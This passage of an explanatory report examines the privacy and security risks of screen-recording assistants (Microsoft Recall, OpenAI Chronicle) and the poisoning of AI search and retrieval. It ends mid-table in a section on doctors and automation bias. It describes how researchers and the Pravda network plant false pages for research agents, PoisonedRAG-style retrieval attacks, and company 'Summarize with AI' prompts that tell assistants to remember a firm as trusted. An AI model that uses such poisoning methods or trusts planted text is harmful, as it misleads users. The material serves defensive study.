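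People can also protect themselves by using separate accounts for different subjects and mentioning fewer details in each. The film experiment suggests that this would help a great deal. But it also makes their posts less useful to everyone else on the site. For example, a patient's description of living with an illness helps other patients more when it includes her age, her work and how her treatment went.

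## Microsoft Recall: an assistant that records the screen

Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes a picture of the user's screen every few seconds and makes the pictures searchable. These can include all the accounts that someone keeps separate for different subjects, since they read them on the same screen. Recall is barely an agent, because it only saves and searches and does no planning. But it records without waiting for a request and cannot send a message or edit a document, so any harm it does comes from observation alone.

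### What Recall saves

Recall runs on Copilot+ PCs, Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, Recall checks the screen every five seconds and saves a picture, called a snapshot, if the screen has changed since the last one. Software on the computer then extracts any text from the snapshot. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) adds that Recall converts the text and images into lists of numbers for searching by meaning, much as many RAG systems do. Recall also stores the time, the window's title and how long the user spent in each app. The user can later type a description such as "red barn", pick a matching snapshot from a timeline and copy text out of it.

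At one snapshot every five seconds, Recall would take at most 5,760 in an eight-hour day. The real number is lower because Recall does not save a new snapshot when the screen has not changed. Someone who reads a page for two minutes without scrolling adds one snapshot instead of 24. The current version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall* says only that Recall takes snapshots "periodically". Unless someone sets a time limit, Recall keeps snapshots until they fill the disk space set aside for them, normally 25 GB on a computer with a small disk and 150 GB on one with a large disk, and then deletes the oldest first.

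A day's record might show a half-written email, a colleague's reply, a salary spreadsheet, a bank balance and a search about a rash. In 2024, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Recall would save financial records and WhatsApp messages but not copy-protected films. Recall does not record sound or continuous video.

### The first version and its withdrawal

Microsoft originally meant Recall to be on by default. The text Recall extracted from the screen went into an ordinary database file that other software on the computer could read. In a test that Willison (2024) quotes, Beaumont infected his own computer with a common data-stealing program. Microsoft's security software detected the program but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the Recall data had been stolen. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the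 database.

Microsoft had said, correctly, that the data would stay on the user's computer. Storing it there protects it from a break-in at Microsoft's data centres, but not from a program already running on the computer. The first version also did not try to leave out secrets. Beaumont quotes Microsoft's statement that Recall would "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers".

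In June 2024, Microsoft switched Recall off by default, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default* reports. Then, on 13 June, it restricted the feature to volunteers who test early versions of Windows, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch* (2026).

Microsoft published a new design that September. Recall now saves nothing until the user opts in, and users can remove it. It encrypts snapshots and decrypts them only in an enclave, an area of memory that even the computer's administrator cannot read. To open Recall, the user has to sign in with Windows Hello, which recognises a face or fingerprint, and the sign-in expires after a while. An icon shows when Recall is saving snapshots.

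Recall reached the public in this form in April 2025. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who points out that the feature is opt-in, "so if you're worried don't do it". This is sensible advice for the computer's owner, but it does not help people who write to the owner.

### What the sensitive-information filter catches

The redesigned Recall has a filter for passwords, national identity numbers and card numbers, which is on by default. Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall* explains that a model on the computer checks each snapshot, and Recall doesn't save those that seem to contain such information.

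The journalist Avram Piltch tested the filter for Tom's Hardware in December 2024, before the public release, and for The Register in August 2025.

| On the screen | Test | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card details at two online shops | 2024 | No |
| Card number and passwords typed in Notepad | 2024 | Yes |
| Social Security number on a PDF loan form | 2024 | Yes |
| Card details in a simple web form | 2024 | Yes |
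| Details next to words such as "password" or "pay" | 2025 | Usually not |
| Bank homepages and account balances | 2025 | Yes |

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers* concluded that the filter left a "gaping hole" in the protection. It's FOSS reports that Recall still saved some card numbers, passwords and Social Security details in the later test. PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers* says the result depended heavily on keywords. The filter apparently needs a label near a number to identify it, and people's private notes often have none.

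One journalist chose all these screens, so the tests do not give a reliable error rate. But even a good filter would eventually miss something, and a thief needs only one clear picture of a card. If 50 of a day's snapshots contained a secret and the filter caught 95% of them, Recall would still save two or three a day.

The account balances are a different kind of gap, because Microsoft never said the filter would recognise them. The filter also does not look for a diagnosis or a quarrel with a relative. Users can list apps and websites that Recall should skip, but they have to think of each one beforehand. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* warns that parts of a listed website can still appear in a snapshot, for example in the browser's history. A much stricter filter would omit so much that Recall's history would be of little use.

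### Why Signal, Brave and AdGuard blocked Recall

Some software makers decided not to rely on users' settings. The messaging app Signal began blocking Recall by default in May 2025. Schneier (2025) points out in *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* that the app does this by repurposing a copy-protection tool. Signal marks its window as protected content, as a film streaming service might, and Windows then hides the window from every program that takes screenshots.

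Signal lets people send messages that disappear after a set time, but a picture of the message can remain if the recipient's computer has saved one. Signal's developers used copy protection to block Recall because Microsoft had given them no proper way to exclude their app. The copy protection also stops users from taking screenshots of their own chats and can interfere with the screen readers that blind people use, so Signal lets users switch it off.

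The web browser Brave also began blocking Recall in July 2025. It labels all its windows as private browsing, which Recall does not save. Brave's developers were particularly worried about people with abusive partners, because a lasting record of their browsing could put them in danger. The ad blocker AdGuard added a setting that stops Recall on the whole computer, because its developers did not think that encryption and filters made constant screenshots acceptable.

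These blocks work only as long as Microsoft keeps respecting the signals they use. Each one except AdGuard's also protects only a single app, and most apps have none.

### One store for everything, and people who never agreed

Before Recall, the information on a typical screen was spread across many places. The bank kept the balance behind its login, the employer kept the spreadsheet on its server, and nobody kept the half-written email that the user decided not to send. Recall saves snapshots of all of it in one store, in order, so an intruder no longer has to break into each service or combine scattered facts about the person.

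If a user deletes a document or a friend withdraws a message, any snapshot Recall took of it remains. Microsoft lets users delete snapshots by date, app or website, but they have to remember to do so. The friend has to ask the user to delete the snapshot and cannot check whether they did.

Recall asks the user for consent, but not bystanders, the other people whose information appears on the screen. If a woman emails her brother about her divorce, his computer may save a picture of her email when he opens it. During a video call, it may save the faces of everyone on the screen, and their words too if captions are on. The other callers cannot see the icon on his computer that shows when Recall is saving.

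Recall differs from keeping letters or taking screenshots, which people could already do, because it saves messages that neither person decided were worth keeping. A sender can judge whether her brother is discreet, but she is unlikely to know whether he has turned on Recall or what malicious software might be on his computer.

Nobody has a good technical remedy for this. Apps could let a sender mark a message as not for recording, as Signal in effect does, but this works only if the recipient's software supports the marking. Users can easily ask for permission before a call, but it is hard to ask everyone who might send them an email.

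### Microsoft's case for local storage and user control

Microsoft argues that Recall is private because the computer does all the analysis itself, Microsoft cannot see the snapshots, and the user can pause, filter or delete them at any time. The researchers who attacked Recall have not disputed that the snapshots stay on the computer. The small exceptions are that Recall sometimes fetches a website's icon from the internet, and that users in the European Economic Area can choose to export snapshots to other apps. How strong Microsoft's argument is depends on who is trying to see the record.

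The redesign protects Recall's history well against a thief who steals the laptop. The disk is encrypted, and a security chip protects the keys to the snapshots and ties them to the owner's sign-in. A thief who has only the laptop gets nothing from Recall. But once the owner has set up Recall, Windows also accepts a PIN as a fallback in case the camera or fingerprint reader breaks. A thief who had watched the owner type the PIN could open the history.

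Partners often know each other's PINs, and a coercive partner can insist on being told. TweakTown's *Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting sensitive data like credit cards and passwords* relays The Register's warning that someone with the PIN can reach the snapshots, even remotely. Such a partner could already read the victim's email and browser history, but Recall would also show messages the victim had deleted and visits to a support group's website. The victim could keep those visits out of Recall by browsing privately, or erase them later, but the partner may then ask about the gap in the timeline. Recall's controls treat anyone with the PIN as the user they are meant to protect.

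Recall is absent by default from company-managed computers. Administrators can make it available, but they cannot start saving snapshots for an employee or view them, so an employer that wants to watch its staff would have to use other software. Recall may pose a greater risk to the employer than to the employee, because someone who opens company files on a personal laptop may save pictures of them where the company has no control. GeekWire reports that the University of Pennsylvania's security office warned in April 2025 of "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and urged its administrators to disable the feature.

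Microsoft's case is weakest against malware running as the user. In 2026 Hagenah published a second tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, he considers the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid", so he did not attack them. When the user opens Recall and signs in, the enclave decrypts the snapshots and passes them to an ordinary program that draws the timeline. The tool inserts its own code into that program and requests the rest of the history from Recall. It does not need administrator rights.

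Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April after deciding that the tool did not bypass a security boundary. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that Windows deliberately lets a user's programs interact, and that antivirus software relies on this too. Thurrott's *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim* sides with Microsoft because Recall protects the data as described until the user runs a malicious program.

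Microsoft is probably right by the conventions of Windows. But in 2024 it wrote that the expiring sign-in "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along'" with the user. Hagenah's tool rides along with the user in this way, and Windows Central's *Why this Windows Recall feature raises real security questions* reports that its access can last long after the user has stopped using Recall. Even without a sign-in, the tool can extract the most recent snapshots and delete the whole database.

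The redesign still made theft harder. In 2024, malware could copy the file as soon as it infected the computer, but now it has to wait for the user to open Recall to get the full history. Malware can take its own screenshots without Recall, but only from the day it infects the computer. With Recall, it can also get the preceding weeks or months, including any passwords that the filter missed.

Hagenah told CSO Online (*Microsoft’s Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction*, 2026) that Microsoft could block his technique fairly easily by protecting the program that draws the timeline. A lasting repair would take much more work, because it would have to keep the decrypted pictures inside a protected area even while the user looks at them. He thinks targeted surveillance with such a tool is realistic. GeekWire reports that criminals have already written malware to steal Recall's screenshots,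 but it describes no victims.

### Chronicle: screenshots sent to a server

In April 2026 OpenAI released a test version of Chronicle, a screen-watching feature for Codex on Mac computers meant to save users from explaining what they had been working on. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context* reports that Chronicle regularly took screenshots and sent them to OpenAI's servers, where a model turned them into text summaries. OpenAI said it did not keep the screenshots after processing or use them for training.

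| | Recall | Chronicle |
|---|---|---|
| Where the analysis happens | On the computer | On OpenAI's servers |
| What stays on the computer | Encrypted snapshots, until the space runs out | Screenshots for six hours, and unencrypted summaries indefinitely |
| What malware needs | The user's sign-in, for the full history | Only access to the user's files |
| What uses the record | The user's own searches | Codex, which can operate other apps |

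Chronicle's users had to trust OpenAI's promise about its servers, which they could not check. A fault on those servers, or a court order, could also affect many people at once. The summaries on the computer had less protection than Recall's snapshots, but a summary contains much less than a picture. A thief who copied three months of summaries would therefore learn less than one who copied three months of snapshots.

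Withholding write access limits the harm a prompt injection can do, as the last row of the table shows. Any web page or email on the screen can contain an injection. If Recall saves a picture of one, the injection can do little, because Recall has no tools for acting on it. Chronicle put its summaries into the context window of an agent that had write access and could click and type in other apps, so malicious text could reach that agent just because the user had looked at it. OpenAI warned that the feature increased the risk of prompt injection.

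OpenAI left it to users to protect bystanders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Chronicle feature lets Codex read your screen, raising privacy concerns* quotes OpenAI's instruction not to record meetings or communications with others "without their consent", but the software had no way to check whether those people had consented.

In August 2026 OpenAI replaced Chronicle with Computer History, which is off by default. IT Brief Australia reports that the new feature records clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of taking screenshots. The record still includes other people, as in a sample entry in Kaspersky's *Dear diary* where the user answers a named man's email about delivery dates. *Dear diary* also notes that any app on the computer can read the files. OpenAI does not offer the feature in the European Economic Area or the UK (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs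 your keystrokes*).

### Saving only what the user chooses

Recall has not spread far. GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it, and Microsoft still labels it a preview. *Windows 11* (2026), a November report on the German site FinanzNachrichten, suggests that Microsoft plans to offer it more widely after some changes.

Microsoft is also testing an alternative called Project Pantheon. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, describes an app that saves only what the user selects and does not record the screen automatically. This would remove most of the accidental collection, since a card number or a friend's message would be stored only if the user chose to save it.

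Pantheon would also lose Recall's main advantage, finding something that the user did not know would matter later. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes Pantheon as a cloud program with no launch date. If it does run in the cloud, users would keep a much smaller record but could no longer count on that record staying on their own computers.

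## The Pravda network: false pages written for AI systems to read

An agent that leaks nothing can still mislead its user if the pages it reads are false. These pages only have to state something untrue where the agent will look, and don't need hidden instructions like those in the EchoLeak email. A group of pro-Russian websites known as the Pravda network publishes millions of articles a year that hardly anyone reads, and some researchers believe the articles are meant for AI systems to read. In 2025, one test found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers, while another found that they did so in 5%. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions the testers asked.

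### How an outsider can influence an answer

When someone asks a research agent for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas, the agent turns the question into several search queries. A search engine ranks the matching pages, and the agent's software selects passages to put in the context window. The model then summarises them in a report.

Outsiders can't choose an agent's search queries, but they often don't need to. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source research agents. Differently worded questions on the same topic kept leading to the same few pages, many of them Reddit threads, where anyone can add a comment. These threads already rank well, so someone who comments on one doesn't need to improve its ranking. The alternative is to publish new pages and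 raise their ranking with search engine optimisation (SEO).

The software keeps only part of what it finds, so planted text is more likely to be kept if it is short or closely matches the question. One of the three agents uses only the three passages closest in meaning to each section of its report. Finally, the model has to accept the claim. The agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance company but were less likely to recommend an invented cryptocurrency.

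In one run, the researchers edited the search result for a Reddit thread to include a 12-word recommendation for Sol Azteca, a restaurant they had made up. In its report, the agent called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the thread. The researchers changed the results only inside their own software, so they put no false text on the web.

### A network with few human readers

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, describes the network in a report reproduced in AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network began in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French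 agency that monitors foreign disinformation, found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the sites.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network probably targets AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

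This evidence of intent is circumstantial. A low readership would also fit an operation that simply rewards volume, and people who make propaganda have reasons to exaggerate its influence. The articles could end up in a chatbot's answers if a developer includes them in the model's training data or if the chatbot finds them when it searches the web. Only the search route depends on what an agent reads while it works, and the agent's operator can restrict searches without retraining the model.

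### NewsGuard's audit

Ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time in a NewsGuard audit published on 6 March 2025 (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

The testers asked about 15 false claims, each in three ways. An innocent prompt asked neutrally about the claim, a leading prompt assumed it was true, and a malign prompt tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. Links to the network's false stories appeared in 56 answers, occasionally in ones that refuted the claim.

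NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated a claim with a warning to be cautious. It withheld the results for individual chatbots and gave no separate figures for the three kinds of prompt. The malign prompts produced 150 of the answers, so they could account for most of the 151 repetitions or for only a third of them. The difference matters to ordinary users because they rarely ask for misinformation.

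Some of the failures came from simpler questions. Six chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine. When the testers asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four chatbots said they had.

### A later test with much lower rates

For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), 28 of them from Copilot, referred to Pravda sites, and only four of the 34 used the site to support the claim.

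Five of the questions came from NewsGuard, and three others covered claims that major news organisations had widely debunked, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The remaining five asked about details found only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The questions about widely debunked claims never led to a Pravda reference.

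The researchers attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic has only poor sources to choose from. The researchers doubt that the network deliberately targeted these gaps, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

The researchers' results are reassuring for most users, though they call the study preliminary. A third of the answers that mentioned Pravda sites without supporting the false claim presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". A reader could conclude from this that the claim might be true.

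### Why the choice of questions matters so much

The academic study shows that the measured rate of references to Pravda sites depends on the mix of questions. Its ten narrower questions, drawn from NewsGuard and from obscure stories, produced 320 answers, of which 10.6% referred to Pravda sites. Its three general questions, put to the same chatbots on the same day, produced 96 answers, none of which referred to those sites.

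The wording of the questions also matters. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had and requested a "yes" or "no", which gives the chatbot an easy way to reject the claim. Their study also used no malign prompts.

But wording cannot explain the whole difference, because both teams asked the same neutral question about the Azov battalion. Timing may also have contributed. NewsGuard's report had been online for almost seven weeks by the time of the academic test, so a chatbot searching for these claims could find them refuted in the report itself.

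The disagreement about whether Russia is grooming AI models therefore matters less to users than it seems. An invented event tends to create its own data void, since reputable journalists have no reason to write about something that never happened until the story spreads. Ridl, a site that analyses Russian politics, likewise says the two studies don't contradict each other, because disinformation does best on obscure topics.

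Studies from 2026 give just as wide a range:

| Test | What the testers asked about | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network, each in three ways | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 neutral questions, three of them on widely debunked claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from a Russian front organisation | 3,000 | About 17% supported or amplified the claim |
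| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated contested or false claims |

Demos, a British think tank, tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created. According to Antipov's account of the test, 52% of the answers directly refuted the claims, and 31% used the organisation's narratives without mentioning where they came from.

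The highest figure comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. The test shows how badly chatbots can do in a data void, but not how often people ask about such topics. "Contested" claims may also include some that are partly true.

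In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a much larger evaluation, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work had suggested, especially when answering general questions about Ukraine. When a chatbot did give the Kremlin's view, it questioned that view more than half the time. They blame the earlier alarm mainly on small samples. People who ask general questions about the war are therefore probably fairly safe, but the risk is much higher when they check a strange detail from social media, which is when many people would turn to a chatbot.

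### Five texts among 2.7 million

Publishing in bulk is an inefficient way to influence an agent. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested how few false texts an attacker needs when they know the question in advance. The researchers picked a false answer for each target question, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and planted false texts in the collections that RAG systems search.

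For a planted text to work, the search had to retrieve it and the model had to give the false answer after reading it. The researchers therefore wrote each text in two parts, one resembling the question so that the search would retrieve it, and one supporting the false answer. They could do this without seeing the collection or querying the model.

The model gave the false answer to 97% of the target questions in one dataset when the collection held five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. The size of the collection gives little protection because the model never sees most of it. If the software passes on the five closest passages, five well-matched planted texts can fill every place. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one text per question.

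The attacker in these experiments could add texts to the collection and knew the exact question. The web is harder to manipulate because an outsider has to get a search engine to return their page and can only guess what people will ask. Zhang and colleagues separately measured the chance that the agent retrieves the altered page and the chance that its report names the planted business once it has. Multiplying the two gives the overall chance that a report names the business.

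| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Named the business after retrieving it | Named it overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The researchers got these figures by adding about 13 words to a single page. They chose topics on which people often rely on forums, and ran all three agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. In their test of 460 questions about medical supplements, the agent recommended a nonexistent supplement in 10% of its reports, which is a lower rate but a more worrying one. After a draft of the study appeared, moderators of a supplements forum said that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through posts there.

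### One false document in a research report

A research agent reads far more than five passages, which might let it notice that one document contradicts the rest. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on 100 research tasks. They wrote false but credible-looking documents with no instructions in them and added them to the search results of two open-source research agents, each running on three models. No report endorsed the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did on average when one document was added. They did not count reports that only mentioned the conclusion.

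Adding more documents made little difference, since three raised the average share of misleading reports only to 61%. Presentation mattered more, as documents written like academic papers misled the agent in 61% of reports, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts. Timing had the largest effect. A document that arrived just before the agent wrote its report misled it in 85.5% of cases, about twice as often as one that arrived at the start, probably because the agent did no further research that could have corrected the error.

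Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three. When the three documents named institutions with little authority, the rate fell to 8%.

The researchers placed the documents where the agents would find them, so these figures don't measure how often false pages on the web reach agents. They do show that agents can read widely without checking what they read. When asked to verify the documents, five models with web access had each correctly identified every one as misleading. Three of those models then powered the agents that accepted the documents as true.

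### The hot dog champion and other recommendations

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tried the method on products that millions of people use. He published a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first, citing a made-up contest in South Dakota. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating his ranking as fact within 24 hours.

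Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed practically no searches for Germain's topic, so his page had no competition. When another journalist, Katie Notopoulos, published a rival ranking, an AI system still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because the BBC and several blogs had by then repeated his claim, although the BBC article had said it was false.

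Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain cites a study of searches for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's blog post that ranked its own product first. He also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online.

Some companies go further and try to change which sources an assistant will prefer later. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. The prompts were typically behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, which asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

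This case is borderline because the link contains an instruction, but the instruction is meant to influence which sources the assistant chooses. The companies were ordinary businesses, including a security firm. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, and could no longer reproduce the behaviour described in several earlier reports. Like ZombieAgent's use of ChatGPT's Memory, the method works only if the assistant can save notes.

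### Checking sources

The most direct defence is to exclude sources with a bad reputation. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose training data was filtered to remove the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions, and GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites that chatbots should not use. Such a list is easy to apply and would have removed many of the links that NewsGuard found. However, the network keeps adding domains, and the same stories remain available from the sources it copies. Reputable sources can also cite unreliable ones. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have regularly cited Pravda sites.

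Blocking whole platforms is more drastic. When Zhang and colleagues excluded Reddit, Wikipedia and six other sites from one agent, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that this score is poor at detecting the loss of first-hand experience. Someone who wants to know how hard it is to cancel an internet contract, for example, may well learn more from a forum than from the company. A list also has to be based on the actual web address, because a model that judges reputation from the text can be fooled by a document that names an impressive institution.

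Requiring agreement between independent sources would stop a single false page. If each of two sources is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time, but if one has copied the other, both will be wrong 10% of the time. The Pravda network's 150 sites look like many sources but mostly repeat the same material, so software would have to trace where a claim began rather than count the pages that contain it. Requiring agreement would also exclude true facts that only one local newspaper has reported.

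Zhu and colleagues tried a version of this by telling one agent to treat claims as unverified until it found a primary source or independent support. They also gave this agent a second check, which went through the finished report claim by claim. Without either defence, 60% to 76% of reports reached the false conclusion, depending on the model. With both, 15% to 62% did. The checking agent searched the same results as before, so it sometimes found the false document again and accepted it as confirmation.

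Visible citations help careful readers see that a claim about hot dogs comes from the champion's own website, but only if they open them. Germain says that people click on links in AI answers much less than they did on search results. Even a reader who does click may see nothing wrong. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a website can recognise an agent and show it a false page while showing people a clean one.

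Automatic filters did badly in tests by Zhang and colleagues. One common filter looks for unnatural language, but the planted texts were more fluent than genuine forum posts, so it would have discarded the genuine posts instead. Alyukov and colleagues recommend filling data voids with reliable reporting, which addresses the cause, but journalists can't refute every invented story in advance.

### One summary instead of a page of links

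People who use search engines face the same manipulation. Researchers coined the term "data void" for search engines, and companies spend billions of dollars a year on search engine optimization. A chatbot may do better than a list of links, because someone who searches for an obscure claim may find only pages that support it. In both NewsGuard's audit and the Demos study, chatbots refuted the claims they were asked about in about half of their answers.

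But a page of links lets readers choose their sources. They can see the name of each site and often several competing headlines, and a nearly empty page suggests that little is known. A summary can hide all of this. It can sound just as confident when it is based on one doubtful page as when it is based on twenty good ones, and the harm then depends on how far people follow it.

Search ranking also protects people less when an agent summarizes the results for them. People mostly click on the first few links, so a false page near the bottom misleads few of them. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, false documents misled 66.2% of reports when they were at the top of the results and 64.5% when they were at the bottom. A manipulator therefore only needs to get a false page somewhere among the results that the agent reads.

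The companies may bear more responsibility as a result. US law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, but Germain suggests this protection may not cover an answer that the company's own system wrote.

Withholding write access keeps an agent's error from spreading automatically, but it does not help the agent recognise a false page. A read-only agent that believes a false page about Sol Azteca can send its user looking for a restaurant that doesn't exist. An agent with write access could also pay a deposit to whoever invented the restaurant, or recommend it on a forum where other agents would count the recommendation as a second source.

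## Wrong advice that people follow: trials with doctors

A read-only agent may give wrong advice because it relied on a false page, misread a good one or made something up. The argument for low risk depends on a person noticing the mistake before acting on it. Researchers have tested whether doctors notice by showing them AI recommendations that were deliberately wrong. The doctors caught some of the errors, but the bad advice also caused them to make many mistakes. The trials used a chatbot and software for reading medical images, not agents that search on their own. They are still a fair test of the argument, because those systems could also only give advice.

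### How advice causes harm

A simple model multiplies three numbers:

expected harm per answer = *p* × *f* × *c*

Here *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, *f* is the share of wrong answers that people follow, and *c* is the average harm from following one. Suppose hospital staff ask an assistant 1,000 questions about drug doses and it gets 2% of them wrong. If the staff follow half of the 20 wrong answers, 10 patients get the wrong dose. The harm may be negligible for a vitamin and severe for a blood thinner.

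An agent that could enter the doses itself would act on all 20 wrong answers, so *f* would be 1. Withholding write access lowers *f* to the share of mistakes the reader fails to catch, but doesn't change *p*. How much this helps depends on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### A trial with 44 doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual reference works. Half the doctors received correct recommendations. For the other half, the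 researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reading the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three doctors scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with correct recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's public registration, describes the scoring scheme as specifically designed to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information, which may have widened the gap. On a simpler measure, participants' first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with correct recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, a gap of 18.3 points after adjustment.

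In the model, *p* was 0.5 because half of the second group's recommendations were wrong. These doctors were right in roughly 76% of cases overall. If they matched the other group's 90.5% on the three cases with correct advice, they must have been right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 29 percentage points, which makes *f* about 0.29. The adjusted gap gives an *f* of about 0.37.

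By this estimate, the doctors reached the right diagnosis in more than half of the cases where the chatbot was wrong. An agent acting on its own recommendations would have got all of those cases wrong. Human review therefore helped a great deal, even though it let many errors through.

Unlike the advice in the trial, real chatbots' advice is not deliberately wrong half the time. With *f* at 0.29, an error rate *p* of 50% produces about 14 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 cases, while an error rate of 5% produces one or two. But *f* may rise as *p* falls, because people who have seen a long run of good advice have less reason to check the next piece. Similarly, the testers approved more dangerous commands after seeing dozens of harmless prompts.

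The trial was also small, took place in one country and used fictitious patients, so it provides no evidence about *c*. It had no group working without AI, so the 29 points are the difference between wrong advice and correct advice. The difference between wrong advice and no advice may be smaller.

Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the consultation. Their notes did not differ significantly from those of doctors without the chatbot, including in diagnosis and treatment plans. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor followed a bad suggestion.

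### The earlier mammography experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had found a larger effect among radiologists. In that study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating used to help decide what happens to the patient next. For each mammogram, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. It was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave them reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

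| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
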